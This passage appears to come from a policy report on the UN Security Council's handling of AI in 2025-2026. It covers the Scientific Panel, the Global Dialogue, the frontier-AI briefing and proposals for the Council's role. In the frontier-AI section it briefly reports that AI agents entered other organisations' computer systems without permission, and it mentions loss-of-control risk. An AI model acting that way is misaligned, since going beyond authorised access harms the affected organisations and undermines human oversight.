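|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any threat to the peace | 15 states | Products, or only a meeting record | General Assembly, once a year |
| Scientific Panel | Non-military AI | 40 experts | Yearly report and briefs | Global Dialogue and General Assembly |
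| Global Dialogue | Non-military AI | All UN members, with others taking part | Co-chairs' summary | Review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Assembly's military AI track | Military AI | All UN members | Resolutions and a report by the Secretary-General | General Assembly |

The Panel and the Dialogue have no legal link to the Council. The Panel's co-chairs may update the Assembly up to twice a year, but they have no equivalent arrangement with the Council. The Assembly also made no provision for sending an urgent warning to the Council, which has primary responsibility for peace and security, although the UN promotes the Panel as a "global early-warning system".

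The timing also doesn't point to a common plan. In August, the General Assembly had set the launch for the week when world leaders gather in New York. South Korea happened to hold the Council presidency in September and chose the same week for the debate, when its president could chair it. It may well have seen an advantage in holding the two events close together, but its concept note mentions neither body. Security Council Report's preview of the debate described both bodies as part of the General Assembly's work on AI.

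Speakers who mentioned other UN work on AI during the debate, such as Brazil and France, disagreed about what it meant for the Council. Mentioning that work could not create a link between it and the Council.

The personal connections are stronger. Guterres opened the Council debate and spoke at the launch a day later, and the launch programme also lists China's Ma Zhaoxu, who had addressed the Council. Bengio briefed the Council more than four months before the Assembly appointed him to the Panel. Jihoon Cha, the ambassador who signed South Korea's concept note, became one of the two co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue on 16 October 2026. He will help lead the consultations on "common understandings", the closest thing to an agreed text that the Dialogue is due to produce. He will know what Council members said about AI in 2025, but he cannot bring the military part into the Dialogue, and South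 Korea has since left the Council.

### How a Panel finding could reach the Council

If the Panel concluded in a 2027 brief that criminals can use widely available AI agents to shut down power grids, the finding would fall within its mandate because the subject is civilian. The co-chairs could present it at the Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May and discuss it with the Assembly in one of their updates, but there is no official route from there to the Security Council.

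The Council would hear the finding from the Panel itself only if a Council member proposed a meeting and had a co-chair invited, which is easiest for the country holding the presidency. Invitations normally pass without a vote. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 debate, the chair proposes inviting participants, hears no objection and declares the matter decided. If a member objected, the Council could vote on the invitation as a procedural question, which takes nine votes and allows no veto, so neither the United States nor Russia could keep a co-chair out alone.

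The finding could reach the Council without a formal briefing. A government could send the brief to the Council with a letter and ask the UN to circulate it as a Council document, as Cha did with the concept note. A Council member could invite the co-chair to an Arria-formula meeting. The Secretary-General could cite the finding when he briefs the Council. Article 99 of the Charter also lets him bring to the Council's attention any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security, though a general scientific finding would be an unusual reason to use it.

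In the chamber, the co-chair could explain how such attacks work and how confident the experts are, but could not recommend sanctions or a resolution in the Panel's name. If a member asked whether an army was already using the same agents against an enemy's power stations, that would fall outside the Panel's mandate, and the Council would need another source. Any Council text would still need a member to draft it and the usual agreement among the 15. However, the co-chair needs only an invitation to address the Council, and Bengio returned in that role in September 2026.

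## The Council's work on AI since the debate, and the argument over its role

The Security Council held at least six meetings in 2026 that touched on AI. The first, a briefing on energy, critical minerals and security convened by the United States on 5 March, did so only indirectly. According to Security Council Report, the United States argued in its concept note that AI and robotics would make the minerals used in advanced technologies even more important, and warned that suppliers in such a concentrated market could use it for political coercion. The United States rejects international control of AI but was willing to discuss AI's raw materials in the Council. The other five meetings took place in the autumn.

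| Date | Format | Theme | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts | None reported |
| 11 September | Briefing | Terrorism, 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Presidential statement |
| 23 September | Ministerial briefing | Safety risks of the most advanced AI | None reported |
| 29 October | Open debate | New technology and the safety of shipping | None reported |
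| 24 November | Public meeting | AI, drones and conflict resolution | None reported |

### Practical uses and terrorism

An informal interactive dialogue is a closed meeting of all 15 Council members, chaired by the Council's president, that doesn't appear in the programme of work. The one on 2 September dealt with how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts, according to *Aware but Unwired*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The centre considers such uses a less contested starting point for the Council than limits on military AI. But they are still disputed. When the Council adopted its 2024 statement on scientific developments, Russia objected that it was not the Council's job to discuss "a new generation of soldiers", and that peacekeeping belonged to a committee of the General Assembly.

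On 11 September France, which held the Council presidency, called a meeting on terrorism. Members had planned a presidential statement, and UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentioned reports of tense negotiations over its wording on technology and which groups to name. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) confirms that the Council issued the statement the same day. It was the Council's first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies. They singled out the internet and drones, which terrorists use to attack infrastructure and public places and to smuggle drugs and arms. They also recognised that new technology can help governments fight terrorism.

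It is less certain that the statement names AI. Xinhua's summary doesn't mention it. *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS published on Prokerala, quotes a sentence that lists AI among the technologies terrorists use, but describes the text as a press statement. Xinhua and UN News both call it a presidential statement, and they are probably right. The sentence IANS quotes also reads more like a summary of the meeting than like the Council's usual formal language. Even if the statement names AI, its subject is terrorism, and AI is one item on a list. It does suggest that members can agree on technology when they start from a threat they all recognise.

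### The briefing on frontier AI

France chose "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, as the subject of the Council's next AI meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the ministerial briefing on 23 September, again in the week when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject falls within the Council's remit because AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in computing, biology and chemistry. In the months before the meeting, AI agents from leading companies had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The Scientific Panel described one such case in a brief published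 as the Assembly session opened.

Yoshua Bengio spoke first, this time as co-chair of the Panel. He named three threats that no country can contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked governments to agree on a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting them, and support for technical methods that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license frontier AI. He rejected companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying that "the race is not a law of nature" but a choice they make. The General Assembly told the Panel not to prescribe policy, so he was presumably speaking for himself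 when he asked for licences.

The other three briefers run AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. He wanted common international standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also asked for fast, accurate reporting of incidents, and for secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to warn each other of new weaknesses.

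Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to assess frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments. His other proposals were common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter to global security. The biological weapons ban is the closest to what the Council already does, since resolution 1540 applies whatever tools a non-state group uses to obtain such weapons.

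Clément Delangue heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and had suffered one of the summer's incidents. He asked for global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, including an obligation to share the full record of what an AI agent did. In his view, the greatest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He therefore wanted more open-source AI and warned against basing policy on frightening stories.

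All four wanted a better system for reporting incidents, but they disagreed on how widely AI should spread. Bengio's licences would let governments stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, while Delangue wanted to make more models available to more people. Each executive had a commercial interest in what he proposed, since Delangue's business depends on open models and large developers can usually afford to meet common standards more easily than small ones. In Xinhua's account, none of the four asked the Council to adopt a text. They asked for cooperation between governments, which could happen in many places outside the Council.

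### How the permanent members responded

Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause it, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is essentially the position the United States took in 2025, when it rejected any centralised control by international bodies. The emphasis has shifted slightly, since Kratsios objected to where dialogue might lead and not to dialogue itself. The Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which became public around the same time. The United States apparently accepts some international arrangements on AI risk if it negotiates them directly.

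The fullest account of the other answers is a Chinese-language report for Xinhua by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing AI's risks is to keep humans in control of it, but that each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. In 2025 Russia had questioned whether the Council should discuss AI as a general theme. Its stress on national decisions in 2026 brought it closer to the United States, but as an alternative to the Council it still prefers a wider forum in which any state can block a decision. The remark about governments may also have been a comment on the meeting itself, where three of the four briefers were company heads.

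China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's call for shared global governance with the American refusal. China took largely the same position in 2025, but the position is too general to show which Council text, if any, China would support.

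Britain and France both wanted rules. The British foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must prepare better for accidents. He argued that countries will get the full benefits of AI only once regulation is in place. Barrot said that AI's abilities must grow in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for AI governance. Kratsios ruled this out, so the United States would have vetoed a French draft resolution along these lines, or refused its consent to a statement.

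### The autumn meetings and a new expert group

Technology remained a theme under the following presidencies. On 29 October the Council held an open debate on how cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks threaten shipping, and how new technology could protect it, according to UN News. The presidency rotates in English alphabetical order and had reached Latvia by November. Latvia had promised in 2025 to continue South Korea's work on AI.

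The 24 November meeting covered the effects of AI and drones on war, and new tools for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping, according to allAfrica's *Security Council Live* (2026), a reprint of a UN report. Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and that they had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. UN News gives background on the meeting but mentions no planned outcome.

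A week earlier, in a video message to a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Guterres had urged delegates from more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). About 100 countries wanted such negotiations, but their attempt failed in the forum that states had chosen for the subject. The treaty Guterres had hoped to see by 2026 is therefore out of reach for now.

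On 18 November Council members held the first meeting of an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. It was the year's most practical development but attracted less attention. In March, Security Council Report had proposed a group with the same name and purpose.

### What analysts propose

The Stimson Center, commenting on the 2025 debate, found it ironic that a Council whose permanent membership dates from 1945 must deal with technologies that develop faster than diplomats can agree. It favoured a narrower focus for the Council. This would at least make drafting easier, since requests at the debate ranged from briefings to global red lines. In the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Allison Pytlak adds that neglecting new technologies would put the Council's own future in doubt.

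Security Council Report's main proposal, an informal expert group, is deliberately modest. One or more interested members can start such a group without a Council product or every member's consent. Britain did so in 2009 for the protection of civilians, as did Germany and others in 2020 for climate and security. The group on civilians usually meets before the Council renews a peace mission's mandate. UN humanitarian officials explain the main dangers to civilians, and members use what they learn when negotiating the mandate. Security Council Report says this has helped make protection a more regular part of Council texts over time.

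A group on technology could work in the same way. Security Council Report gives the example of a cyberattack on a country's energy system, which might endanger civilians, breach sanctions, involve terrorists and hamper peacekeepers all at once. Each of the Council's existing groups and committees would examine only part of it. But members can stay away from an informal group, and its discussions commit nobody. If Russia or the United States ignored the group, its analysis could still inform other members' drafts, but either country could later strike out the resulting text.

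The organisation also suggests that interested members make voluntary commitments, as Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did in 2021 when they promised to prioritise women, peace and security during their successive presidencies. More than 20 current and former members have since endorsed those commitments, though they have carried them out unevenly. Members who made similar commitments on technology could hold an open debate every year and hand over notes at the end of each presidency, which would make the Council less dependent on one country's enthusiasm.

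Security Council Report proposes that the General Assembly ask the Secretary-General how the Assembly and the Council could complement each other on cybersecurity. It also proposes reviving the Group of Friends on E-Governance and Cyber Security, a group of interested states, as an informal channel between them. The chair of the Assembly's new permanent forum on cybersecurity and active Council members would brief the group regularly. Similar efforts have had mixed results. In 2005 the Secretary-General recommended a small committee to link the two organs' work on small arms, but states never set it up.

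The Center on International Cooperation looks more directly at AI and identifies five gaps in the Council's work:

- The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- It is unclear when AI could create a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force.
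- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

The centre adds that the Council has created no systematic way to draw on the Assembly's new processes and scientific bodies. Bengio's appearance in September is consistent with this, because France invited him and the next presidency had no duty to ask him back. The new expert group could help with the first two gaps if it invites Panel members and discusses particular countries.

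The centre thinks a formal subsidiary body, or a new agenda item on AI, would need more consensus among the permanent members than exists. It prefers to adapt the Council's existing arrangements by holding regular briefings, making better use of its sanctions experts and using AI tools in peace operations. It sees a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than a lack of suitable bodies and procedures. That assessment is fair, but it limits what any of these proposals can achieve, because changing procedures won't create political will.

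The centre also argues that speeches matter even without a formal result. When states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control", it says, they gradually help to form customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. But a custom becomes law only if states also act on it in the belief that the law requires them to. Speeches are weak evidence of this while some of the same states are developing the weapons in question.

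### The case against a larger Council role

Many governments think the Council should leave AI largely to others. They can accept the risks of AI and still object, first, that the Council would duplicate other work. Besides the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, the UN now has talks on military AI. Member states and civil society groups met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls this the first such gathering under UN auspices. Brazil has argued that another forum on cybersecurity in the Council would divert scarce resources and make agreement harder. The same applies to AI, particularly for small delegations that cannot follow every meeting. States that dislike the results in one forum can also take the subject to another.

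A second argument is about legitimacy. If the Council made binding rules on AI, 15 states would be legislating for all 193 UN members. This matters more for AI than for a particular war, because rules on AI could affect every country's industry, research and public services. Even some governments that want an active Council accept this. Switzerland, which drafted the 2024 statement, said about cybersecurity that writing rules is the Assembly's prerogative. Brazil's warning against treating AI too much as a security matter is related, since developing countries that want access to AI could lose from rules written mainly to contain threats.

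The veto makes the legitimacy problem worse. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and every permanent member could block a rule that constrained its own armed forces or companies. The Council could therefore regulate weaker states while exempting stronger ones. The Center on International Cooperation itself expects permanent members to resist limits on the military AI they are developing. Rules that exempt the most capable developers would do little to reduce the risks Bengio and the company heads described.

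Finally, the United States and Russia regard control of AI as a national matter. National governments can inspect a company, fine it or take it to court, and the Council can do none of these things directly. Countries also differ in how much risk they will accept for the sake of growth, and a national government answers to its own people for that choice. Russia also objects to Council meetings on cyber incidents because investigators often cannot establish who carried out an attack, so a meeting may become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

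These arguments apply more strongly to the Council writing general rules than to briefings or an informal expert group, which bind nobody. The duplication argument is also incomplete, because the Assembly handles civilian and military AI in separate processes, while the Council can consider both together. The argument from national control is hardest to defend when an AI system built in one country causes harm in another, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

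### Applying rules that others write

Supporters of a Council role answer the charge of law-making by saying that the Council can apply rules written by others. Security Council Report offers small arms as an example. In 2001, states at a conference convened by the General Assembly agreed on a programme to control guns through better national laws, secure stockpiles and tracing. The Council has addressed the same problem in particular wars by imposing arms embargoes, appointing experts to trace supply routes, and telling peace missions in countries such as Liberia and Haiti to help disarm fighters.

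The Council has already done something similar with technology, without anyone having to write a new rule. In September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, Algeria called for a Council meeting. Russia, usually a critic of Council meetings on cybersecurity, used the meeting to urge Lebanon and other states to use a directory of national contact points that governments had created through a General Assembly process.

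This reply is only partly convincing for AI, because there are few rules to apply. Cybersecurity has the Assembly's voluntary norms, but governments have agreed on little about AI beyond the principle that existing international law applies. The Panel cannot prescribe rules, the Global Dialogue does not cover military AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons have stalled. The Council could apply general principles, such as the duty to spare civilians, to an army's use of AI, but it would have to decide what they require of a particular system, which comes close to making a rule. Estonia's draft on cybersecurity failed in 2021 partly over how international law applies.

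The comparison also fails because different parties would have to comply. The Council's small-arms measures apply mostly to countries at war that have no veto, while the companies that build the most capable AI are largely in the United States and China, which both have one. Progress on small arms was also slow. The Council first debated them as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first general resolution on them in 2013. The reply is more convincing for peace missions, sanctions and armed groups, where the Council already has the powers it needs and no permanent member would have to accept limits on its own AI.
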